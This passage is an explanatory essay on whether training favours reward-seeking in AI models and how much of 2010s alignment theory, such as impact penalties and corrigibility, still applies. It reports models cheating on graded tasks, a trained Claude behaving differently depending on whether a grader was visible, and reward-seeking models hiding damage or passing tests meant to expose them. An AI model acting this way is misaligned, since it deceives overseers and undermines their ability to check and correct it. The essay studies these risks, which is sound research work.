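A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reward-seeking helps on every kind of task. If developers spread 1,000 updates over 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 chances to be strengthened, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards gets 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit gets about 10 chances and the reward-seeking habit still gets 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. Turner had noted in 2022 that a broad curriculum might strengthen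 thoughts about reward from many directions at once.

However, trying to do what the user wants is also useful in every task, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage. The advantage comes from tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, for example because the tests are faulty. Developers could therefore reduce the pressure toward reward-seeking by fixing those tasks, without making training less varied.

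### How much of the old picture returns

These findings make part of what the theorists of the 2010s assumed plausible again. Some models now act on beliefs about what earns reward, even against their developers' wishes, and more training can strengthen this tendency. Goodharting is therefore harder to dismiss as a problem only for hypothetical agents.

But the old theory also assumed that an agent pursues one fixed goal everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Its behavior depended on the situation in a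 way that a single utility function over outcomes would not naturally describe.

Training could also favor motives other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. Redwood Research's work on how training selects among motives treats the outcome as depending partly on how likely each motive was to begin with, as in Bayesian updating. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to protect some other goal, so their results don't refute Turner's narrower claim about agents that primarily value the reward signal.

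The return of reward-seeking also strengthens the case for the old remedies less than one might expect. If developers added an impact penalty to the grader, a reward-seeking model would be careful where it expected the grader to notice damage, and would have a reason to hide damage elsewhere. The agents in the original theory applied the penalty to their own predictions, so hiding damage from people would not by itself have reduced the penalty. Assistance games avoid this problem in theory, because the robot gains nothing by fooling the human, but someone still has to judge the result during training.

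### Healthy turnover or avoided problems

Turner makes the fullest case that the field was right to move on. He rejected the formal work's picture of how agents acquire goals, and from 2023 he worked on steering vectors, a form of activation engineering that he could test immediately on real networks. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind considered limited optimization but said they were not pursuing it because it would lose planning ability.

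Gavin Leech, the main author of the 2023 shallow review, was less confident about the field's direction. He said the field's actual plan was to combine a dozen techniques that work on systems weaker than people and hope for the best. Large developers were relying on AI-assisted supervision, which he thought would fail if capabilities jumped suddenly or a model generalized badly and irreversibly. Taylor and colleagues had already objected in 2016 to safeguards that work only while a system is weak.

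Højmark and colleagues describe a concrete version of this worry. Training against bad behavior may only teach a reward-seeking model what graders check, and the model could then pass the tests meant to expose it. In that case, current models would be easy to test, but the results would be misleading.

Turner regarded the theorems as the comfortable option, and critics say the same of experiments on today's models, so each side can accuse the other of choosing the easier problem. The case that the shift was healthy is strongest for side effects, because language models capture a great deal about which changes people mind, and this was hard to express in the formulas. The case is weaker for shutdown, which Soares and colleagues had called a wide-open problem. Eight years later, the reviewers could find about three people working on corrigibility.

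Leech also complained that the field had no shared knowledge of which ideas researchers had abandoned, or why, and the five proposals support him. Turner published detailed reasons for leaving AUP, but the apparent end of Krakovna's work on impact measures is mentioned in a comment, and the graveyard entry for quantilizers gives no reason.
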